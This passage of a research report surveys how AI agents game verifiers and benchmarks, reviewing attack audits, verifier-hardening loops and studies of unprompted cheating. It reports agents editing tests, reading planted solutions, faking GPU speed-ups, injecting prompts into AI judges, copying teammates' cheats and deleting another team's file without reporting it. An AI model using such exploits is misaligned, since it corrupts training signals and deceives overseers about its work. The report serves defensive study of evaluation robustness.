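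The strong judge, however, scored 80 in both subjects, no worse than the panel members, so when it credits a criterion that the panel rejects, the panel may be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates lower bounds because all three members must reject a criterion, but the rates are lower bounds only if the three rarely make the same mistake.

AI judges often do make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority of 100 people as the correct answer. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

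n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli measured φ at 0.39 on the main dataset, which makes nine judges worth 2.2 votes. At the same correlation, three judges would be worth 1.7. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. The task differs from grading medical answers, so the correlation may differ too.

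A model can also learn in training to exploit weaknesses that judges share. Liu and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a judge that reasons before scoring, and the gold judge's scores for the model rose sharply. In the 100 answers they read, the model consistently refused the request, invented a policy that forbade it and praised its own refusal. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On a creative-writing benchmark that GPT-4.1 judges, the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target the trick did not help.

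Even without such tricks, judges can disagree sharply. In the science experiment of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one judge without a rubric preferred the untrained model in 90% of comparisons, and another preferred it in 1%. A developer with only one of these judges would have drawn a confident conclusion that depended on which judge it was.

A panel of judges from other model families is still useful for spotting problems, since a growing gap between its scores and the training judge's is a reason to look at the answers. Agreement between the panel and the training judge is much weaker evidence that the answers are good. Human experts could settle more of these cases by grading the trained model's own answers, but the expert labels Mahmoud and colleagues used were for answers by GPT-4 models.

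## Audits in which an AI attacks the verifier

Developers can look for a verifier's weaknesses before training. In an attack audit, they tell a capable agent to get full credit without doing the task. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

These audits measure what cheating a verifier lets through, and an agent that nobody has told to cheat may do so far less often. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack 112 tasks from DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, and confirmed passing hacks on 9 of them (8%). Of 1,344 passing solutions that leading models had submitted in ordinary runs, AI reviewers confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. Both figures are lower bounds, and the first counts tasks while the second counts solutions, but the attack success rate clearly doesn't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary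 runs.

An agent told to cheat may solve the task instead. Rajan attacked SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix reported bugs in real software. When the attacker had not seen the official fix, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" turned out to be that fix. In most audits, an AI judge reads the successful attempts and discards the honest ones. Rajan instead ran each exploit and the official fix on the same inputs, and counted the exploit only if the results differed.

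### BenchJack

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to attack a whole benchmark at once. They first sorted the causes of known incidents into eight classes of flaw. In one such incident, a model copied official fixes from project histories.

| Flaw class | Example |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent's files and the tests share one environment |
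| Answers shipped with the test | A public code repository contains the answer key |
| Code execution in the evaluator | The grader runs part of the agent's answer as code |
| Prompt injection | The answer contains instructions to the AI judge |
| Weak string matching | One long list of common short answers matches many answer keys |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | A crash during scoring does not count as a failure |
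| Trusting untrusted output | The score comes from a file that the agent could have written |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has administrator rights that the task doesn't require |

In this report's terms, prompt injection, weak matching and gaps in the logic are blind spots. An answer key the AI can reach is a leak, and the other four classes mostly make tampering possible.

BenchJack works in three stages. During reconnaissance, the agent reads the benchmark's code and maps the points where an agent's output enters the scoring. It then scans for each class of flaw and records what it finds and where. Finally, it writes a program that gets the highest score it can without solving any task. This program must go through the benchmark's official entry point, use a default or minimal agent, and rely only on information and actions available to a model during a normal evaluation. Without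 these rules, a developer could "hack" any benchmark by feeding in the answers.

Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten widely used benchmarks. It reported 219 flaws and got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving any tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the testing tool automatically loads a configuration file that the agent can add to the project, and this file can make every test report a pass.

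The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor measure of how badly it is broken. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task, and one flaw that affects every task is enough for a near-perfect score. Isolation failures and trust in untrusted output enabled most of the benchmark-wide exploits, although isolation failures were not among the most common flaws.

### Separating the verifier and repairing it

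*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* reports an audit of 1,860 command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 attacked the tasks without being able to read the verifiers' code. They passed 4,848 times, and an AI judge classed 3,632 of these passes as hacks. The hacks covered 409 tasks, or 22%. The researchers checked the first 49 hacked tasks by hand and found no mistakes by the judge.

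*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, reports the same 3,632 hacks but counts 323 hackable tasks out of 1,968, or 16%. Both papers report 238 hackable tasks in the SETA collection. The count for the Terminal Bench family rose from 85 in the earlier paper to 171 in the later one, so the percentage of hackable tasks is less settled than the number of hacks.

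Many tasks had more than one weakness. One task was to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed it with empty software packages that had the right names, with a dummy process posing as the display server, and with a fake command that printed the three resolutions. Blocking any one of these would have left the others open.

The researchers therefore repaired verifiers in two steps. The first step separated the verifier from the agent's workspace. Their system runs a reference solution in a disposable environment, notes which files it changes, and uses them to list the outputs a solution must deliver. After the agent finishes, only the listed files go to a fresh environment, where the verifier checks them. SplitBench has a similar design, but here the list of permitted files can also be repaired, because a list that is too broad can let tampered files through.

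The second step is the loop of attack and repair. The attacking agent, or "hacker", reads the verifier's code and gets three attempts per round. The repairing agent, or "fixer", may patch the verifier, the agent's environment or the list of files. Three safeguards protect legitimate solutions: the replay of stored solutions, the honest attempt by a new agent, and a reviewing model that checks that the patch does not remove or hide tests, or change what counts as completing the task.

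Testing a patch against the stored solutions alone is not enough. On a task to build an image classifier, one patch passed with all 11 stored solutions, but it had dropped from the list a file that a new, equally valid solution needed. The honest solver therefore failed, and the fixer restored the file.

Removing all three safeguards made the verifiers look more secure, because the success rate of attacks by Claude Opus 5 with access to the verifier's code fell from 63.1% to 57.5%. But the pass rate of its honest attempts also fell, from 91.2% to 71.2%. An attack success rate should therefore be read alongside an honest pass rate, for the same reason that soundness should be considered alongside completeness.

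### What the attacker knows

The main test used 102 Terminal Bench tasks. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, played both hacker and fixer for up to 15 rounds. Stronger models then attacked the results, with three attempts per task in each condition. These are the rates per attempt for Claude Opus 5:

| State of the verifiers | Cannot read the verifier | Has a list of known exploits | Can read the verifier | Honest attempts that pass |
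|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| After separation | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After the repair loop | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

The first and third columns of attacks use the same final verifiers, tasks and attacking model. The only difference is the attacker's knowledge, which raises the success rate fivefold. A claim that a verifier withstands 88% of attacks therefore means little unless it also states that the attackers could not read the verifier.

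Separation was very effective against the eight known exploits, all of which hijack software that the verifier runs in the agent's environment. After separation, the attacker did better without the list of these exploits, which may have distracted it. Separation had almost no effect against an attacker that could read the verifier's code, because such an attacker can see what the verifier fails to check and submit work that exploits those gaps, without needing to tamper with the verifier.

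The repair loop lowered the attacker's success rate in every condition, but least when the attacker could read the verifier's code. Reading the original verifiers raised the success rate by 29 points, while reading the repaired ones raised it by 51. The repaired verifiers therefore depend more on keeping their code secret, contrary to Kerckhoffs' principle that a system should stay secure even when attackers know how it works. Many benchmarks publish their verifiers, and an agent in training can learn about a hidden verifier from its rewards. For a verifier meant for long-term use, the safer figure to plan with is 63.1%, the success rate of attackers who can read the repaired code.

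The informed attacker broke 71.6% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, and on those tasks about 88% of its attempts succeeded. Most of the remaining weaknesses were therefore easy for it to exploit repeatedly.

Knowledge of the verifier was just as important for the defenders. When the hacker inside the loop could not read the verifier, informed attacks by Opus 5 still succeeded 91.2% of the time after all repairs. The 102 tasks were ones that Luna could both solve and hack, so these rates do not describe Terminal Bench as a whole.

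### Zero per cent on KernelBench

The June paper by Zhong and colleagues seems to report a much better result. They applied an earlier version of the loop to KernelBench, where an agent writes programs for graphics processors (GPUs) and earns more for faster ones. Gemini 3 Flash attacked and repaired the verifier. The attack success rate of the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 76% to 0%, and from 62% to 0% when it worked from published exploits. Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 61% to 0%.

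None of these attackers could read the verifier. Zhong and colleagues collected the attacks once and scored the same submissions against each version of the verifier, so 0% means that those particular attacks stopped working. They tested a single task, because all the KernelBench tasks they used share a verifier.

The October study returned to KernelBench with 53 tasks and new attacks on each version. After repairs, Opus 5's success rate again fell to 0%, from 93.1%, when it could not read the verifier. When it could, the rate fell only from 98.1% to 81.1%. The models, tasks and scoring thresholds differ between the papers, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, the June verifier would probably also have failed against an attacker that could read it.

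One exploit from June shows why reading the verifier's code helps an attacker. KernelBench calculates the score by dividing the running time of a reference program by that of the agent's program. A hacker that had read the verifier slowed down the reference program and reported a speed-up of more than 93,000 times. Zhong and colleagues note that an agent could have thought of this without seeing the code, but none did in 49 blind attempts at that task.

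The June loop also ended with a verifier that rejected every honest solution from both models. To save computation, Zhong and colleagues had checked each patch only against the reference solution. That solution didn't use the standard method for loading custom GPU code, although the task instructions showed it. The fixer blocked the method along with the exploits, and nothing in the loop flagged the mistake. After the researchers had the fixer relax the two defences responsible, 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and 92% of Opus's passed, and the attack success rate stayed at 0%.

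On Terminal Bench, where an AI solver checked the patches, the June loop reduced successful blind attacks from 39% to 17%, but honest passes also fell, from 76% to 65%. With the October version, honest passes fell by only about two points. This suggests that replaying stored solutions and reviewing patches were worth adding, though the tasks and models had also changed.

### An agent that can query its own verifier

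An agent that cannot read a verifier may still be able to query it. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* tests this with an agent that designs machine-learning models and gives reasons for its choices, such as "this feature matters". The verifier checks a reason by doing the opposite, for instance by removing the feature and retraining. If accuracy drops, the reason mattered. The verifier's score V is the average drop over the agent's reasons, so the agent can raise V by leaving out weak reasons.

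The agent searches for designs with a high value of Q + λV, where Q is a design's accuracy and λ is the weight on the verifier. Before asking whether the agent games V, the researchers ask whether V matters to the search at all. They measure this with the pressure ratio:

ρ = (average of λV over the run) / (standard deviation of Q over the run).

Suppose accuracy typically varies by 0.02 between designs, and the verifier contributes 0.001 on average. Then ρ is 0.05, and the agent can almost completely ignore the verifier.

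In the researchers' own earlier system, ρ was between 0.007 and 0.089, partly because a rule reduced the verifier's weight when accuracy was low. On one dataset, the rule cut the average weight to about a third of what they had set. Finding no gaming in that system would therefore have proved little.

They then raised the weight until ρ reached 64 on one dataset, and the agent still did not state fewer reasons. This is weak evidence of robustness. When the researchers told the agent how the score worked and asked it to state fewer reasons, it stated 18% to 35% fewer on four of six datasets. The agent could game the score this way but had not discovered how. Its feedback never mentioned the number of reasons, and it had at most 38 proposals to notice the pattern. The researchers call their null result largely structural.

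In the last experiment, the agent could test up to four features per round before committing itself. On four of the six datasets, it then stated fewer reasons and a larger share of them passed. The agent may have selected the reasons that passed rather than reasoned better. On a credit-scoring dataset, the share that passed rose from 40% to 50% even though the verifier's score on data the agent had not seen fell from 0.034 to 0.016.

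The researchers present this as preliminary evidence, based on one model with three runs per setting. Only two of the changes in the number of reasons or their pass rate exceeded the difference they saw when they ran an identical set-up twice. The scoring rules also cap the score of designs with ten or fewer features. For credit scoring, the agent with test access chose only designs that small, so the cap may explain part of the fall.

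The pressure ratio can become very large simply because accuracy hardly varies, and a low value does not mean that the verifier had no effect. In the earlier system, the verifier changed which final design was chosen in 5 of 18 runs, always between designs of equal accuracy.

An attack audit that finds nothing calls for the same caution. The auditors should show that their attacker was trying and could have found an exploit if one existed. A simple control would be to plant a known flaw and check that the attacker finds it.

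### Fuzzing before training

Some flaws are simple enough to find without an agent. Ray generates wrong answers from templates and runs each one through two verifiers, the one under test and a stricter one. Any answer that only the first accepts is a candidate exploit. The procedure runs on an ordinary computer in plain Python.

Ray tried this kind of audit on verifiers with planted bugs. The verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong answers in mathematics, 87% in tool calls (structured requests to other software) and 56% in programming. Ray then added checks one at a time to see which were worth adding. In mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced false acceptances from 83% to 23%. Rejecting answers that contradicted themselves made no further difference, but comparing numbers more strictly eliminated the remaining false acceptances. For tool calls, checking the values in the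 request as well as its form helped most.

These zeros cover only the kinds of mistake that Ray's templates produce, and Ray had designed the strict verifiers with those mistakes in mind. Existing checkers did less well. Math-verify, a widely available mathematics checker, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All 10 mentioned the right number but didn't give it as a final answer in the format Ray required, so whether accepting them was an error depends on the specification. Another checker accepted none of the 60, but it could parse only 76 of the 100 test answers, compared with 90 for math-verify. A checker for tool calls accepted none of 80 wrong calls because it could not parse any of them. Ray therefore recommends reporting how many answers a verifier could parse alongside how many it wrongly accepted.

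Fuzzing is a sensible first step because it takes few resources and catches elementary bugs. But it cannot replace an attacker that can read the code and invent attacks that are not in the templates.

### Whether repeated repair converges

The evidence suggests that repeated repair removes the flaws a particular attacker can find, but often leaves many others. In the October study, the loop stops when the hacker fails three times in a row on a repaired verifier. If a remaining flaw gives it a 20% chance of success per attempt, the hacker will fail three times in a row about half the time.

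In one KernelBench task, which was to compute averages quickly, the hacker first overwrote the stored correct answers with zeros and returned zeros. After one repair it read the stored answers instead, and after another it altered the reference program. It then returned correct results when the verifier checked them and empty ones when the verifier timed them. After the fixer made the verifier check the timed results too, the hacker computed one result and reused it, which worked because the inputs never changed. The fixer supplied new inputs for every run, the hacker failed three times, and the loop marked the verifier as robust. Opus 5 then found another exploit, which moved the computation to the CPU, where the GPU timer did not measure it.

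The averages also show slowing progress. For Opus 5 without access to the verifier, attack success on Terminal Bench was 13.1% after five rounds and 12.1% after fifteen. With access, it was still falling, from 72.9% to 63.1% over the same rounds. More rounds would probably have lowered it further, but there is no evidence here that it would have approached zero. Repeated repair worked better than a single repair based on up to 15 collected attacks, which left attacks with access to the verifier succeeding 72.5% of the time without the safeguards and 83.3% with them.

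Stronger attackers find more hacks. On the same 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Rajan found that Claude Sonnet 4 could hack 22.4%, while Sonnet 5.5 could hack an average of 57.8% over three runs. Some of these hacks may be valid alternative fixes, since Rajan counted any difference in behaviour. When he counted only differences on inputs that the bug report described, the figures fell to 8.2% and 21.8%, but the stronger model still hacked more than twice as many tasks.

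Manual repair has not eliminated these attacks either. SWE-bench Pro is a harder variant of SWE-bench. Its maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours on a second version, repairing or retiring 480 of the 731 tasks. Rajan's attacker still hacked 23 of 100 sampled tasks, given one attempt without seeing the tests and one with the tests visible.

It can even be hard to tell whether a repair worked. Rajan had a language model write tests to block known exploits, and 62% of the tests that gave a clear result rejected the official fix. An AI judge reported that one set of repairs had fixed seven of eight hackable tasks, but when Rajan ran the tests, they confirmed only one. Eight tasks is a small sample, but running a new test against both the exploit and a correct solution takes little work and relies much less on opinion.

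Any attacker that looks for ways to get credit without doing the task will miss some verifier errors. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) examines runs that do the task and also do something nobody requested. In AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated phone apps, one task is to request money from colleagues who haven't paid their share of a dinner. An agent that sends one of the requests twice still passes. Its score is the same as for a correct run, so a search for higher scores will not find the error. Separating the verifier from the agent does not help, because the agent never touches the verifier.

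Abrich found such cases by adding a deliberate mistake to correct runs and checking whether the verifier detected it. In AppWorld, the mistake was to repeat the last action, and the verifier accepted six confirmed errors in 48 tasks. Counting the new records was enough to reject all six duplicates while still accepting the correct runs. In WorkArena, which tests agents on business software, the mistake was to fill in an extra field. When the verifier checked only once after submission, it accepted all 36 otherwise valid runs with this mistake.

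Rajan found a similar gap in attacks on scientific tasks. An agent with an hour per task failed to hack any of the 61 tasks it finished. Rajan then corrupted the reference solutions' outputs, for example by rescaling them or replacing values with blanks, and 5 of 40 graders accepted clearly wrong results. The attacking agent had finished four of the five tasks with these graders and scored zero on each.

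Repeated patching comes closest to removing every exploit when a benchmark's design is sound to begin with. After one round of patches, BenchJack's original exploits failed on almost all of the ten benchmarks. But when Wang and colleagues let it attack again, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of the patched benchmarks. Those four already kept the agent well separated from the scoring. After three rounds, fewer than 10% of tasks were hackable on each of the four, and none were on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld. The same coding agent, Claude Code, both attacked and patched the benchmarks, so a different attacker might have found more exploits.

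On the other benchmarks, such as those where the agent could run in the same process as the evaluator, new exploits kept getting around the patches. Wang and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks need a redesign. A few tasks may also need a redesign, however careful the verifier is. Zhong and colleagues mention a task to erase a file securely by overwriting it several times, but from inside the test environment the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

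## How often agents cheat when nobody asks them to

Behavioural tests, unlike attack audits, measure how often an agent cheats when nobody tells it to. Two agents that can both write the lookup table for the sorting task may differ greatly in how often they do it.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in more than 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. One method was to replace the function that tells the time, so that the scoring program mismeasured o3's speed. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), METR found in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark.

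### Disagreement about what counts as cheating

These rates depend on which runs are judged to contain cheating, which is often debatable. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts any shortcut that the rules ban or that lies outside the task's scope. By that definition, four models cheated in 9.1% to 14.1% of their runs on cybersecurity tasks, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI also found that, when asked, the models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. They often described the action as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

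Cheating rates can also vary widely between audits of similar tasks. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, cites a NIST audit that found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and another audit that found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis had 22 models attempt 23 cybersecurity tasks, audited every run individually, and found cheating in 37.1% of the passes. The audits covered different models and did not all use the same denominator, so stricter auditing explains only part of the gap, and the rates alone are not enough to work out how much.

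Researchers have tried to avoid such judgements by setting tasks that no agent can pass honestly, or by planting shortcuts and automatically recording when an agent uses them.

### Tasks that no honest agent can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes existing programming tasks and changes the tests to contradict the written request. In the sorting example, the request would still be to put the smallest number first, but a test would require the output [1, 2, 4] for the input [3, 1, 2]. Any program that passes this test violates the request. A second version of each task keeps the original test and adds another with the same input but a different required output.

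Both versions use 103 hard LiveCodeBench problems, which need only one file, and 349 SWE-bench tasks, which involve whole software projects. Agents could read and edit the tests and submit several times, with feedback on failures. Their instructions were to stop and explain if they found a faulty test.

When one expected value in a task's tests was wrong, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of LiveCodeBench problems. Some agents edited the tests or wrote code that recognised the test inputs. Others wrote code that counted the calls to a function, so that it could return different results for the same input.

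A pass proves that the work breaks the specification, but not that the agent meant to cheat. In one SWE-bench task, Claude Opus 4.1 gave an outdated setting priority over its replacement, as the altered test required, and explained that this preserved compatibility with older code. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. An AI monitor accepted the explanation. Across the SWE-bench tasks, such monitors caught only 42% to 65% of the passes, compared with 86% to 89% on LiveCodeBench, so a cheating rate measured by an AI judge may be far too low for complex work.

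The tasks are also unusual because honest work always fails. When the researchers let agents end a task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. So at least for the OpenAI models, the high rates were partly due to agents having no option to ask for help.

### Shortcuts that record their own use

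*Hack-Verifiable Environments* keeps the tasks solvable. It gives agents text games and a simulated file system with planted shortcuts, such as a hidden file containing the answer or a bug in the game's code. In two-player games, an agent can also read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent sees. The software records each use of a shortcut, so nobody has to interpret the agent's reasoning.

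The researchers tested 12 models on 21 games, with three games in each series. Averaged over the four kinds of shortcut, the share of series with at least one hack ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Rates for individual shortcuts varied widely. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited the planted bug in 28% of series. GLM-5.1 opened the hidden solution in 10% and read its opponent's instructions in 60%.

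In series of ten Wordle games, models often needed several games to discover the hidden answer, but once they had used it to cheat, they almost always did so again.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 ordinary command-line tasks. They put an "admin" folder in the agent's workspace, as if somebody had left it there by accident. It contained a reference solution, the tests and a notice explaining what the files were for. File monitors recorded whenever the agent opened or changed one of these files.

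Automatic recording removes disagreement between judges only because the designers have already decided what counts as cheating. Roth and colleagues say that the notice forbids agents to explore the folder, but the text they print contains no such ban. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. The monitor recorded a hack, though many users would call the agent's behaviour honest.

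Roth and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because the monitors detect only planted shortcuts. The rates are lower bounds on shortcut use in general, but they can't be treated as lower bounds on deliberate cheating, since some of the recorded visits may have been innocent.

The effect of difficulty also differs between the two approaches. Agents used planted shortcuts more often on harder command-line tasks, as they had in the text games, perhaps because they turn to shortcuts when they get stuck. In *ImpossibleBench*, they cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier, probably because no task there has an honest solution and an agent needs to understand less of a simple project to get around its tests.

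### Instructions not to cheat

Roth and colleagues tested the obvious remedy of telling the agent not to cheat. They ran every task once with no added instruction and once with each of four instructions, ranging from a general warning to an explicit ban on the folder. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent opened or changed a planted file.

| Agent's model | No instruction | "Avoid any hacking vulnerability" | "Avoid any information leak" | "Don't open solutions or tests" | "Don't read the admin folder" |
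|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

(The column headings paraphrase the instructions.)

The second column of figures matters most for an unknown blind spot, because a developer can't name a shortcut that nobody has found. A general warning roughly halved the cheating rate for four of the five agents, but they still cheated a good deal. Gemini's rate rose, though with one run per task the difference could be chance. Explicit bans worked much better, although GLM-5.2 found a gap in one. When told not to read the folder's contents, it reasoned that the ban didn't cover running the files.

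In *ImpossibleBench*, the prompt's wording made an even larger difference on single-file problems with contradictory tests. Under the two loosest prompts, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time. Under the strictest prompt, which told them to stop if a test was wrong, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. One of the loose prompts also asked for code that passed all the tests, so agents given that prompt had conflicting instructions. On SWE-bench, the strictest prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Hiding the tests there brought cheating close to zero, but agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

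Telling an agent not to cheat may also lead it to a different shortcut. Kouremetis told models not to search the internet for solutions, then tried a harsher prompt that listed prohibited behaviour and threatened automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% overall. Under the harshest prompt, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and cheating increased in four. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the systems that ran the test.

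### Cheating in teams

Agents increasingly work in teams and build on one another's code, so a test of a single agent may not predict what a team does. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Most of the agents ran one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

The agents received LiveCodeBench problems from *ImpossibleBench*, each with one wrong expected value. Their instructions banned code written for particular test inputs and told them to stop and explain why if they couldn't complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7% broke the rule.

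Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 agents that shared a record of their submissions. The record labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated even though the record was empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. This sentence described the verifier without lifting the ban on cheating. When single agents were given the sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents had an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 did.

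In later rounds, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This comparison probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because cheats were more likely to appear on problems that were easy to cheat on. A controlled experiment used a planted record to avoid this problem, and adding one accepted cheat to it raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

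Catching the cheat gave only partial protection. When an AI reviewer replaced the automatic verdict, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it (34%) went on to cheat.

Vaid suggests that agents may copy an accepted cheat because it looks like permission and because it shows them a method that works. Agents copied identical code much more often when the record listed it as accepted, which suggests they took acceptance as permission. But many copied it even when the record listed it as rejected, which suggests they were also learning the method. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might therefore reduce copying, though Vaid didn't test this.

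Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating if they came early. When the record contained one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the cheat was labelled as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Cheating spread in some settings but not others. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, and without accepted labels, cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see an accepted cheat. However, Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so it remains unclear which developer's models best resist bad examples.

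### Gray Swan's tracker

In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of 20 models on more ordinary work. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, defeating the purpose of the task and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was using and didn't report it.

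| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The ranking of the best models is uncertain because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

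GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% and o3's 30% come from tests with different tasks and definitions, so they don't show that cheating has nearly disappeared. Comparisons within the tracker are safer, and in those Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Claude Opus 5.

### What a low rate supports

A low cheating rate can justify relying less on the verifier in ordinary use. Suppose two agents each solve 30% of their tasks honestly, and the verifier accepts every correct solution and every cheat but no honest mistakes. If one agent cheats in 0.8% of runs, about 3% of its accepted solutions are cheats. If the other cheats in 62.8% of runs, the share is 68%. Choosing the first agent avoids most of the accepted cheats without any change to the verifier. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, gave a similar reason for testing: "You want to know there is reasonable alignment in there by default."

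On a narrower reading, a low cheating rate shows good behaviour only on the shortcuts tested and under the incentives applied. GPT-5.4's results with hidden solutions and planted bugs show that even a rate of zero can be limited in this way.

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the measured rate of cheating depends on the benchmark. Roth and colleagues ran the model on their own benchmark and, for comparison, on *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) and *ImpossibleBench*. *EvilGenie* is a set of programming problems in which the agent can read and edit the visible tests but doesn't know that there are hidden ones.

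| Test | What counts as cheating | Rate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| *EvilGenie* | Gaming the visible tests of a solvable problem | At most 2% |
| AISI's cybersecurity tasks | Taking a banned or out-of-scope shortcut | 12.6% |
| *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, no instruction | Opening or changing planted files | 34.5% |
| The same, told not to open solutions or tests | The same | 0% |
| *ImpossibleBench* | Passing a test that contradicts the task | At least 78% |

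METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated before, the news site Forkast reported, but a developer who had seen only the first row would have thought the model unusually trustworthy. Models also rank differently on different benchmarks. Of the four models that Roth and colleagues ran on all three benchmarks, GLM-5.2 opened planted files most often but cheated least on *ImpossibleBench*.

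The evidence favours the narrower reading but doesn't rule out the practical one. A developer whose tasks resemble Gray Swan's scenarios has good reason to prefer a model with a low cheating rate, and perhaps to check some of its routine work by sampling. But an agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs will still cheat about 80 times in 10,000 runs. When a team of agents shares a record, whether the verifier catches the first cheat also affects whether the other agents copy it.

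A low cheating rate is a much weaker reason to relax a verifier that provides the reward in training. Training can change the agent's tendency to cheat after it has been measured, as it did in Khalifa and colleagues' experiments.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that notices it is in a test may also avoid shortcuts it would otherwise take, which would make its measured rate of cheating too low. A folder of answers left in plain view might well make it suspicious. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This prevents a model from memorising them, but the model could still notice that a scenario looks artificial.

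Models that recognise a test don't always behave better. MIRI describes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answers online and decoded them. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game an assessment of whether it would deliberately underperform, but was completely mistaken about what the assessment measured in about 70% of the samples where it tried. Test recognition could therefore raise or lower the measured rate of cheating, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

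Monitoring agents on real tasks avoids some of this uncertainty. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. But real tasks have no planted files and usually have an honest solution, so a monitor must again judge which runs contain cheating.

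## Cases from production training and public evaluations

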